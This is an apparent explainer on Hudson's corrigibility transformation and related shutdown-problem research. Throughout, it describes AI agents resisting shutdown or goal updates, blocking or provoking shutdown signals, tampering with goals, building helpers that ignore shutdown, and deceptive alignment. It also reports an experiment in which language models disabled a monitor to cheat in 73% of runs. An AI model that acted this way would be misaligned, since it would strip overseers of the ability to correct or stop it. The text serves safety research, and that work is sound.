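# Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation: turning a goal into one that accepts shutdown and correction

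## Why an AI would resist correction, and where two earlier remedies stop

The corrigibility transformation is a procedure that rewrites an AI agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to resist shutdown or a change of goal, yet still pursues its task as well as before. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto first described it in 2025 in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The full paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2025 and then at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hudson released a revised version in August 2026, and considers the paper more up to date than the post and the better introduction to the idea.

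*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technical term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

### Goals, updates and the incentive to avoid change

Hudson works in the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called a reward. A goal here consists of a reward function, which sets the reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 100 if it comes immediately, 90 if it comes one step later and 81 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0, only the reward for the present action counts, and researchers call such a goal myopic.

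What an optimising agent does depends on the action-value, written Q. This is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, R is the reward function, E is the average over possible outcomes, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q.

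An update is a change that someone outside makes to the agent's goal. Shutdown counts as an update because it can be treated as a switch to the goal of shutting down immediately. The agent has an incentive to resist updates because, in computing V, it expects to act later on whatever goal it then has but scores those actions by its current goal. Suppose an update would replace the goal of making paperclips with the goal of planting trees. The agent can foresee that it would then plant trees, which is worth next to nothing by the paperclip standard. Any action that makes the update less likely therefore has a higher Q, other things being equal. Hudson quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, since being shut down would stop it from pursuing its current goal.

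One exception is an agent with a myopic goal that concerns only the outside world. Nothing after the next step matters to the agent, so it loses nothing by shutting down after that step. But such an agent is also poor at anything that takes planning, so Hudson does not regard plain myopia as a solution.

Developers may want to change an AI's goal for several reasons. They may have specified it badly, as when a company trains a chatbot to win users' approval and it learns to flatter them. The AI may have learned the wrong goal because the training examples did not distinguish it from the intended one, or the developers' own wishes may have changed since release. Resistance can also arise during training, because training works by updating the AI. An AI that has half-learned a goal and understands its situation could behave as its developers wish merely so that further training does not change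 that goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* treats it as one form of incorrigibility.

Current language models show at least some of this behaviour. For the August 2026 revision, Hudson gave three models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would have them shut down if it detected the intention to cheat. When the prompt also mentioned that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73% of runs on average. Because the prompt supplied both the goal and the option to disable the monitor, the experiment doesn't show how often models would look for a way to do so unprompted.

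For Hudson, corrigibility concerns only updates that come through channels developers have designated as legitimate, such as a shutdown button or a code phrase. If an agent had to accept every change from anyone, outsiders could manipulate it.

### A shutdown signal on the direct path

An example adapted from Hudson illustrates the incentive. An agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching a target. On the direct path, there is a 90% chance that a shutdown signal arrives before the agent reaches the target. The agent can instead take a detour to a button that blocks the signal, which reduces its reward by 10. If a signal arrives, the agent can also refuse it without penalty. Hudson specifies only the order of the scores, so the numbers here are illustrative. The path is short enough to ignore discounting.

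Taking the direct path and making the detour are base actions, which are things the agent does in the world, apart from its decision about updates. The agent can accept or refuse updates with either action, so it has four choices.

| Choice | Score under the original goal | Score if shutdown pays 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Detour, refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Detour, accept | 90 | 90 |
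| Direct path, accept | 10 | 190 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight ahead and refusing updates, since it then always reaches the target. The detour yields 90 whether the agent accepts or refuses updates, because no signal gets through. Going straight ahead and accepting updates, which is what the developers want, is the worst choice because the agent shuts down with nothing nine times in ten, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

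If the developers remove the option of refusing, the direct path is worth 10 and the detour 90, so the agent takes the detour and blocks the signal. It still resists correction, but now has to put effort into doing so. The developers could also attach a penalty to the button, but Soares and colleagues argue against this approach. As long as the agent gains by avoiding correction, penalizing known evasions gives it a reason to search for others that the penalty does not cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never runs that search.

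Designers could also reward the agent for shutting down. If the reward for shutdown is 200, going straight ahead and accepting shutdown is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190, more than any other option. But the agent now does better with a signal than without one. A certain shutdown would bring it 200, so it would give up as much as 10 to make sure the signal comes. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to get people to press it.

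They prove in general that too low a reward for shutdown gives an agent an incentive to prevent it, and too high a reward gives the agent an incentive to cause it. In the example, if the agent again cannot refuse and receives c for shutting down, the direct path is worth 0.9c + 10. This exceeds the 90 from the detour only if c is above about 88.9. Once c passes 100, the agent gains from shutdown. Values between these limits keep the agent on the direct path without making it prefer to be shut down, but the lower limit depends on how much the detour takes away from the agent's reward. If the detour took away 1 instead of 10, the lower limit would rise to about 98.9. The less it takes away, the closer c must be to 100, the amount the agent would have earned by carrying on.

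### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for a goal that would solve the shutdown problem:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise to cause a press.
4. The agent builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
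5. In all other respects the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The list is harder to satisfy than it may look, because an agent that meets the last requirement exactly will devote no resources to meeting the others. Hudson has at times preferred a narrower definition. An earlier post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, treats corrigibility as "a lack of resistance to having goals modified" and the rest as separate problems.

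The 2015 paper's main candidate is utility indifference, an idea that goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong pictured a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would target the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI were indifferent to whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to interfere.

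Soares and colleagues turn this into a formula. In their model the agent takes an action a₁, people then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes one last action. Let U_N be the ordinary goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. Without a press, the agent's score is simply U_N. With a press, it is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. The second subtracts what it expects to earn from the shutdown goal, so the two cases are equal on average. Since f does not depend on the last action, it cannot distort that action, and the agent does shut down after a press.

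In the running example, shutdown on the direct path now gives the agent a utility of 100. Going straight ahead and accepting is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100, the same as going straight ahead and refusing. The detour is still worth 90, so the agent no longer gives up utility to block the signal. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not give up any ordinary utility to change the probability of a press. But when refusing doesn't reduce its utility, as in this example, the agent has no reason to accept.

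The condition "if nobody pressed" creates a worse problem. The formula averages over the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and the agent can influence which cases those are. The 2015 paper gives the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expectation given no press is then 10, and the formula also gives the agent 10 on average when the arm presses, so the agent builds the arm. On a larger scale, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best one. If it cannot reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment so that people press it. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from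 the philosopher David Lewis. The agent acts as though a commitment to press after bad luck could prevent the bad luck.

The other failure is that the agent has no incentive to make the systems it builds stop on command. If it were writing control software for construction machinery, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stoppable, because the formula compensates it for any loss under the shutdown goal.

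Hudson says that utility indifference encourages an agent to manipulate its beliefs so that it anticipates high utility just before shutdown, and that the method does nothing to keep newly created agents corrigible. The point about new agents matches the 2015 paper, but the point about beliefs fits less well. In the coin example, the agent raises a conditional expectation by changing the world, without deceiving itself or anyone else. Once the arm is in place, an unpressed button really does mean heads. The two problems are related, because an agent that could inflate its own forecasts would have another way to raise its compensating utility wherever that utility depends on them. But Soares and colleagues do not describe self-deception. They come closest when they say that the agent acts as if it believed a press was impossible, and that Armstrong's version of the method also leads agents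 to act as if on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

They thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. The agent would consider what it would have earned if the button had stayed unpressed, instead of looking only at the cases where it does stay unpressed. Hudson's transformation is related in that it gives the agent a real option to refuse. They thought indifference to shutdown in newly built systems would be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also warned that U_S is difficult to write down. If an agent receives a shutdown signal halfway through constructing a building, it is unclear whether it should drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once or spend days taking the structure apart.

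### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the agent's goal instead of its reward for shutdown. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. When considering an action, it can carry it out at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to the human, and the human knows which. Acting at once yields 10 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +60 and switches the robot off when it is worth −40, so the average is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, which is 20 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never loses by deferring, and that it strictly gains whenever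 it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain comes entirely from the information in the human's choice. If lightning tripped the switch at random half the time, leaving the switch in place would be worth 5, and the robot would do better to disable it. This approach improves on indifference because it gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working.

However, the robot loses this reason to defer if it has no uncertainty. A robot that is certain the action is worth 60 gets 60 by acting and 60 by deferring to a faultless human. If the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, deferring is worth only 54 on average, so the robot acts on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot has no doubt about the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

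Human error weakens deference even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the human misjudges the earlier action, worth +60 or −40, with probability e in either case. Deferring is then worth 30 − 50e. At an error rate of 20% that is 20, twice what the robot gets by acting at once, and at 40% the advantage is gone. (The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake.) The authors do not treat weaker deference as purely a defect. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve the problem, because an excessively unsure robot is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

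Later work has varied the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed the particular model of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) matters more for safety, because it drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, an AI has some code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code fits. Old-system code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New-system code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the AI always asks permission, the human does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the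 average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

So an AI that fully shares the interests of a perfectly rational human can still do best by sometimes bypassing the off switch. Giving the human better information does not reliably fix this. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues found that the AI asks less often when the human can see the full version number rather than just the first digit.

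All these versions assume that the AI is trying to serve the human. Suppose instead that the developers mistakenly give the robot a fixed goal that values the action at +60, when the action is really worth −40 to the human. The human will press the switch. That would lower the robot's score by 60 and teach it nothing, so the robot disables the switch. Soares and colleagues had described much the same problem in 2015. An agent that sets out to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it will readily investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about the facts of satisfaction, so it doesn't consider that satisfaction might be the wrong target.

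This is also Hudson's main objection. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* acknowledges that the off-switch game's lead author disputes that the game solves corrigibility, and concludes that it shows only that an aligned AI does what a human wants. Developers most need an off switch when they have given the AI the wrong goal, so Hudson wants a method that works for any goal.

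## Building the corrigible goal step by step

Hudson starts with whatever goal the developers have, even a mistaken one, and changes how the agent earns reward for pursuing it. In the running example, the developers want the agent to go straight ahead and accept, but that choice ranks last under the original goal. Hudson moves it to first place in four steps.

### Paying the forecast at once

The first step makes the goal G myopic. The reward for an action becomes its action-value under G:

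R_M(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a)

Unlike an ordinary myopic agent, this one receives all the reward an action is expected to bring under G as soon as it takes the action. If a move towards the target will eventually bring a reward of 100, the agent gets 100 for the move itself, so it chooses the same actions as before.

Once the agent has received its reward, it has no reason to care what happens later. It takes the future into account only through a forecast, and the designers can choose what that forecast assumes.

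Myopia alone doesn't make the agent any safer, because the forecast still drops when an update is likely. If the agent cannot refuse the update, the direct path is still worth 10 and the detour 90. It therefore still blocks the signal, but now for the higher immediate reward rather than to protect later reward.

### A refusal that costs nothing

Next, the developers let the agent refuse updates. With each base action a, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel in the meantime. The refusing version of the action is a₀ and the accepting version is a₁. Hudson suggests replacing the "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button, which makes shutdown a request the agent can refuse.

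This leaves the agent no reason to block the signal, since it gets 90 by blocking and 100 by going straight ahead and refusing. The same holds for any other way of avoiding the signal that would get it less than 100, such as deceiving the operators. The developers don't need to think of these in advance, which answers the objection Soares and colleagues raised to penalties. The agent still resists, but through a single yes-or-no decision.

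The argument works only if the agent loses some value by blocking the signal. If it could press the blocking button without losing anything, both routes would be worth 100 and it might take either. Hudson therefore advises developers to ensure that an agent loses value by disrupting designated channels. If the button lay on a shortcut worth 101, the agent would take the shortcut and block the signal as a by-product. This does not count as incorrigible, because the agent would take the shortcut even if signals had no effect.

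The option to refuse without penalty also leaves the agent's defences against outsiders in place. Suppose a thief sends the signal on the direct path through a channel that the developers never designated. The agent cannot refuse this signal without penalty, so the direct path is worth 10 and the detour 90. The agent therefore takes the detour and blocks the thief.

### Scoring every action by the value of refusing

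The third step removes the reward for using the refusal. Both versions of a base action now receive the score of the refusing version:

R_I(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀)

The direct path scores 100 and the detour scores 90, whether the agent accepts or refuses updates. Accepting no longer lowers the score, so the agent takes the direct path and has no preference between accepting and refusing.

The forecast must also assume that the agent will pursue the original goal after the current move. Suppose the route takes two moves and the signal can arrive only during the second, so refusing during the first can't prevent a later update. If the forecast assumed that the agent would accept updates on its next move, going straight ahead would be worth 10 and the detour 90, so the agent would take the detour and block the signal one move early. Hudson avoids this by computing Q as though the agent will act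 on G from the next move onwards, refusing updates whenever G favours it. Going straight ahead is then worth 100 again.

### The bonus for accepting

A small reward for accepting breaks the tie. The complete transformed goal G_C has a discount factor of zero and the reward function

R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·[i = 1]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the current state and s′ the next one. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on s′, so the agent can receive its reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out.
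- aᵢ is the base action a together with the decision about updates, where i is 0 for refusing and 1 for accepting.
- Q(s, a₀) is the action-value under G, with G's own discount factor, of taking a, refusing updates, and then acting optimally for G.
- δ is the acceptance bonus, a fixed positive number.
- [i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses.

With δ = 1, the scores in the running example come out as follows.

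| Choice | Original goal | After step three | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, accept | 10 | 100 | 101 |
| Direct path, refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detour, accept | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Detour, refuse | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The agent now goes straight ahead and lets the signal stop it.

The size of δ doesn't affect which route the agent takes. The agent can accept with any base action, so the bonus raises the best score for each route equally. At δ = 1,000, the direct path scores 1,100 and the detour 1,090, still a gap of 10. An error in the forecast also cannot make the agent refuse, as long as the accepting and refusing versions of the action use the same forecast.

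The bonus also gives the agent no reason to provoke a signal, because the agent gets it for deciding to accept updates, whether or not one arrives. Suppose the agent could give up 5 units of reward to make a shutdown signal certain. With a reward of 200 for shutting down, as in the earlier example, the agent would do this because it would score 195 instead of 190. Under the transformed goal, the same move scores 95 + 1 = 96, less than the 101 for going straight ahead.

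Myopia also keeps the bonuses from giving the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent valued future bonuses at a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of them after the present move would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and shutdown would end the series. With a discount factor of zero, the agent values only the bonus for its present decision.

### When an update helps the original goal

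In the cases so far, refusing an update has been at least as good for G as accepting it. Hudson notes that this can fail when an update changes the agent's abilities as well as its goal. Suppose an update on route X would also give the agent a better motor, so that X is worth 100 if the agent refuses the update and 120 if it accepts. Route Y offers no update and is worth 110. The original goal favours X with the update, but the formula uses X's value without the update, 100, so the agent picks Y.

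The remedy is to score each base action by the better of its two versions:

R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = max[Q(s, a₀), Q(s, a₁)] + δ·[i = 1]

X now scores 121 with acceptance and Y scores 111, so the agent takes X. This variant gives the agent no reason to block updates, because if an update would hurt the original goal, the action keeps its score for refusing. But it again gives the agent a reason to seek updates that help that goal. In this example the agent would give up almost 10 points to get the motor, so developers who want an agent with no interest in causing updates should use the simpler formula where they can.

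### A real option instead of an imagined one

Hudson stresses that the transformation does not trick the agent. It changes only what the agent wants. The agent can know that a signal is likely, that accepting will shut it down, and that its developers designed its goal to make it accept. When it forecasts the result of refusing, refusing is an action it could take.

This separates the method from utility indifference, which relies on the condition that nobody presses the button. In the coin example of Soares and colleagues, a transformed agent has no reason to build an arm that presses the button after tails. If it refuses updates, a press after tails changes nothing, so its expected utility is 5 with or without the arm, minus any utility lost in building it.

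The forecast is still partly hypothetical. Q(s, a₀) is calculated as if the agent will go on pursuing G, but an agent with the transformed goal will accept updates on its next move as well. Still, the agent could refuse every update, so the forecast describes something it could do. The drawback is that developers must install a shutdown request that the AI really can ignore, and an agent that has failed to learn the transformed goal may well ignore it.

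A refusal that sometimes fails brings back a little of the old incentive. If one refusal in a hundred fails, going straight ahead and refusing is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 100 = 99.1, so a detour that reduces the reward by only 0.5 becomes worthwhile. Hudson suggests also conditioning the reward forecast on the refusal working, which restores the value to 100. Since refusals nearly always work, this condition stays close to ordinary experience.

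Conditioning on survival can make an agent's forecasts depend on very unlikely scenarios. If someone presses a button that reliably forces shutdown, the few scenarios in which the agent keeps running may involve gods, aliens or a simulated world. Hudson argues that forecasts of reward in such scenarios are close to guesswork, so an agent that relies on them may behave strangely.

### Thornley's proposal

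Hudson makes a related criticism of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, counted in steps until shutdown. The agent chooses at random between a short life and a long one, no matter how much someone improves either. The training method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues apply this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They measure an agent's performance against the best possible for a life of that length, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains.

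Thornley derives a decision rule called Neutrality+ from this condition and several others. For each possible length of life, the agent calculates an action's expected utility given that length. It then adds up the results, ignoring how its action changes the probability of each length. Thornley compares this to how you might live if you were certain you couldn't affect when you would die. You would still make plans, but you wouldn't try to postpone your death.

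In the running example, such an agent goes straight ahead even though it has no option to refuse. If it is shut down early, it gets nothing on either route. If it survives, it gets 100 by going straight ahead and 90 on the other route. Hudson's agent makes the same comparison, but here the agent has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving to get the 100.

Under Thornley's proposal, agents can know exactly how their actions affect the chance of shutdown, but they do not care about that chance. Thornley considers this an advantage over schemes that rely on the agent holding a false belief, because the agent might later discover the error. Hudson describes the proposal as restricting the agent's beliefs, which is not Thornley's position.

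Hudson's more serious objection is that very unlikely events can dominate the agent's choices and greatly reduce its performance or corrigibility. Thornley's own examples show the loss in performance. In one, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it adds another $100. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time and working only 1% of the time, so working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The agent still steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more than working whether or not it is shut down.

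Thornley shows that the weight given to each length of life can be adjusted, so that the agent acts as though short lives were, for example, twice as likely as long ones. Adjusting the weights doesn't help here, since stealing is better for the agent at both lengths. His main reply is that an agent that steals and then lets people shut it down has done limited harm, and that they can retrain it to value legality and try again.

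The criticism about corrigibility also has some basis. Thornley describes an agent that would see it as evidence of its own power if it resisted shutdown and survived. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip if it stops early and three if it survives. If it makes a feeble effort to resist, it makes none if it stops early but expects to make 11 if it survives. The agent gives the two outcomes equal weight, so it compares totals of 4 and 11 and resists. Thornley answers that the agent will make only a feeble effort, because surviving after so little effort is the strongest evidence of power. In his example, this effort raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects such effects to fade as agents learn how powerful they are.

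Thornley also concedes that his agents can manage the news. In his version of the coin example, the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown after one result of the toss. Doing so raises the agent's expected utility, given a late shutdown, from 2.5 to 3.3. He thinks this will rarely matter, because the agent must be able to bind itself in advance and will usually have to give something up to do so. Hudson's criticism therefore holds for particular cases, but Thornley has identified most of them himself. He also offers the proposal only as a third line of defence, after training AIs to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown.

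Thornley objects that agents under Armstrong's version of utility indifference make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost surely interrupt them, and this objection also applies to Hudson's transformation. Suppose the agent in the running example could instead do a quick job worth 30 before any signal arrives. A transformed agent scores each option by the value of refusing the signal, so it prefers the direct path, at 101, to the quick job, at 31. It then accepts the signal and earns 10 on average. With weights of 0.9 on early shutdown and 0.1 on survival, Thornley's agent would take the quick job, because it would value the job at 30 and the direct path at 10.

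### Comparison with earlier approaches

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016), avoids the incentive to block interruptions by having the agent learn the best policy for its goal as though nobody ever interrupted it. The agent follows that policy unless a person signals otherwise. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lists this among methods for agents that do not resist people changing their actions, including by shutting them down.

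Some learning methods make this possible because they estimate a move's value by assuming that the best available move will follow, even when it doesn't. If a person stops the agent on the direct path, its estimate for that path can stay at 100. But if the agent's description of the world includes the shutdown signal, it will notice that nine trips in ten end with nothing, and the estimate falls to 10. Hudson objects that the method works only when that description leaves out both the agent and the signals, which a capable agent would almost certainly notice. In the transformation, the 100 comes from the option to refuse, so the agent can know about both.

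| Approach | Assumption about the goal | What the agent may know about itself | Gain from blocking or provoking an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | Any goal that places no value in itself on which goal the agent has | That people can update it and that it can refuse | None from costly blocking or from provoking; the maximum variant rewards seeking helpful updates |
| Utility indifference | Any ordinary goal, plus a separate goal for shutting down | That it has a shutdown button and what the button does | None from a change in probability alone, but it can gain by arranging a press after bad luck |
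| Off-switch game | The human's own utility, about which the robot is uncertain | That it has an off switch | None with a rational, fully informed human; it can gain by blocking if the human errs or knows too little |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | Any goal the agent can learn as though nobody interrupted it | Nothing about itself or the signals | None that it can foresee |

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a transformed agent has no reason to keep the signal channel working. It gets its bonus for accepting even if no signal could reach it. If keeping its receiver charged reduced its reward by 1, the agent would score 100 by charging it and 101 by not charging it, so it would let the battery run down.

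In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt also want an agent to be safe to switch off at any time and to keep people well enough informed that they request shutdown whenever it would be beneficial. Hudson's transformation provides neither property, so developers would have to write both into the original goal.

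## What is proved, and what the proofs leave out

### A general test for corrigibility

Hudson defines corrigibility by comparing two versions of the world. One is the real world. In the other, updates that arrive through designated channels leave the agent's goal unchanged, at least in some set of states C. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions are the same in both:

A*(s; P) = A*(s; P_C) for every state s and every set of states C

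Here A* is the set of actions with the highest expected reward, P gives the probabilities of outcomes in the real world, and P_C gives them in the altered world. If the agent would choose differently if updates had no effect, it was choosing partly because of their effect.

In the running example, the original goal fails the test. Under that goal, the only best choice in the real world is to go straight ahead and refuse, which brings 100. If the signal had no effect, going straight ahead and accepting would also bring 100, so there would be two best choices. The transformed goal passes because the only best choice under it, in either world, is to go straight ahead and accept.

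The test is informative only if the forecast inside the reward is recalculated for the altered world, as Hudson's proof requires. If the rewards were held fixed, the myopic goal from the first step of the construction would also pass, even though an agent that has this goal and cannot refuse will block the signal.

A goal can also meet the definition of corrigibility without making the agent accept updates. If the developers gave the bonus for refusing instead of accepting, the agent would refuse in both worlds, so its goal would count as corrigible. The definition rules out choosing actions for their effect on updates, but acceptance has to come from the bonus.

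### The main theorem

By Theorem 3.1 in the 2026 version of the paper, transforming any basic goal produces a corrigible one. A goal is basic if it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by taking the same base actions as under the original goal and always accepting updates. Up to the first update signal, it scores as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation.

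Hudson says that only basic goals can become corrigible. Making paperclips is a basic goal, but adding the aim of staying devoted to paperclips makes it non-basic, because an update would then reduce the reward directly. Hudson says the transformation still stops agents with non-basic goals from resisting updates merely as a means to an end.

The proof follows mostly from the definitions. A transformed agent maximizes only the reward for its present action, which is the forecast for refusing plus any bonus. As long as the agent refuses, no designated update takes effect, so the forecast is the same in both worlds and the ranking of actions does not change. As for performance, a base action that is best under the original goal also has the highest forecast for refusing, so agents with the two goals take the same base actions and face the same situations until a signal arrives.

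This last step requires that the world respond to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. But people who know that an agent accepts correction may treat it differently. Hudson expects this to help the transformed agent, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with it. It could also hurt the agent, because a customer who needs a job finished without interruption might prefer one that nobody can stop.

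The transformation can improve performance. In the running example, an agent that cannot refuse gives up 10 to block the signal, while a transformed agent keeps that 10 whenever no signal comes.

The proof uses the simple formula and does not carry over to the variant that scores each action by the better of refusing and accepting the update. Suppose an update on route X brings both a better motor and a new goal. X is worth 100 if the agent refuses the update and 105 if it accepts, while route Y is worth 110, so the agent takes Y in the real world. In the altered world, where it would get the motor and keep its goal, X is worth 120 and the agent takes X. Because the two choices differ, the agent fails the test.

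### Performance, interruption and tampering

Hudson also proves that no other goal would do better by the original goal's standard in a world where designated updates have no effect. That world is a natural place to compare corrigible goals, since they lead to the same choices there as in the real one. But the comparison ignores what is lost when the agent is stopped, which is why the transformed agent passed up the quick job worth 30 and earned only 10 on average. An agent whose goal was to do only the quick job would also be corrigible, and it would earn 30.

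The definition of corrigibility considers only changes to the agent's later goal, but a real shutdown may also stop an action halfway and leave the world in a different state. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if the agent's best actions don't depend on these effects either. Hudson shows that the transformed goal is interruptible because the forecast is conditional on refusing the update, so the score excludes anything that would follow from accepting it.

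Giving the agent its reward early also protects against goal tampering, in which an agent changes its own goal to one that is easier to satisfy. Suppose an agent could rewire itself so that standing still brought a reward of 1,000. An agent that wants to reach the target gains nothing from this, because it would then stand still instead of reaching the target. But training might have taught the agent to value reward itself, whatever goal it comes from, in which case the agent would rewire itself.

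Hudson tests for tampering by capping the value of each outcome at what it would be worth if the agent had kept its original goal. If the cap changes the best action, the goal encourages tampering. The transformed goal passes even when the agent has learned to misvalue states where its goal has changed, as long as it values states correctly when its goal has not changed. The developers give the reward before the agent carries out its action, so any tampering or attempt to inflate its own predictions comes too late to affect the reward.

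The forecast could still be wrong. An agent that has mislearned the original goal may predict high value for rewiring and therefore choose it. Hudson replies that training selects against this error, but this claim is not part of the theorem.

Conversely, Hudson proves that under further conditions, a goal can be interruptible, or safe from tampering no matter how the agent mislearns it, only if its reward does not depend on how an action turns out. So anyone who wants these guarantees has to reward actions in advance in some way.

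### Agents that create other agents

A corrigible agent would be little use if it soon handed its work to an incorrigible one. Hudson uses "secondary agents" to mean the helpers and successors an agent creates, and any that those create in turn. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and encourages the creation of only those agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

The basic transformation doesn't ensure this. Suppose an agent can build a helper whose work is worth 20. Making the helper accept shutdown reduces that value by 2, and there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down before it does anything, so it is worth 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8. A helper that ignores shutdown is worth 20. The agent forecasts these values as if it will refuse its own updates, but it cannot refuse the helper's shutdown, so it builds the helper that ignores shutdown.

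Hudson's extension lets each agent refuse updates to itself and all its descendants, so an update to the helper needs approval from both the helper and its creator. When the creator forecasts the value of refusing, it assumes that nobody will shut down the helper, so the two versions are worth 18 and 20. To offset the remaining gap, Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents, set high enough that the best forbidden action scores below the worst permitted one. The agent also gets a bonus for accepting all updates to itself and its descendants.

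The resulting goal is recursively corrigible, and until the first update, an agent with this goal performs as well as one with the original goal plus the penalty. In the example, the agent builds the corrigible helper and accepts the extra loss of 2.

A penalty alone would also stop the agent from building the incorrigible helper, but the agent would gain more from a loophole. Adding the veto reduces the advantage of building an incorrigible helper that escapes the penalty, compared with building a corrigible one, from 12 to 2.

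The theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. No such list exists, and it isn't obvious what should be on it. Candidates include writing a script that keeps running, starting a copy of an existing model, and persuading someone else to build a system. Hudson says the method needs a better account of where one agent ends and another begins, and that the veto may be hard to engineer. The veto also makes a failure more serious, because an agent that had not properly learned the transformed goal could refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants.

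Hudson's narrower definition of corrigibility leaves this requirement out. *Simplifying Corrigibility* justifies the omission by comparing the creation of an incorrigible agent to starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth. A corrigible agent should avoid all three because they are disastrous or irreversible, not because they involve resisting correction. On this view, developers should write a preference for small, reversible effects into the original goal. They can do this because such a preference is an ordinary ranking of outcomes, whereas a lack of resistance to shutdown is hard to express as one.

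That makes the definition of corrigibility simpler, but according to the post, no solution for safe, reversible behaviour is ready to use, and almost nobody was working on one. Until one exists, developers would still need the extension or some other way to control what their agents build.

### Channels and the people who use them

The theorem does not break the tie between blocking a signal and letting it through when the agent loses nothing by blocking it. If the penalty for the detour is set to 0, the two routes are equally good whether or not the signal has any effect, so the goal counts as corrigible even if the agent blocks every signal. The goal also counts as corrigible if the agent disables a channel as a side effect, for example by letting its receiver's battery run down.

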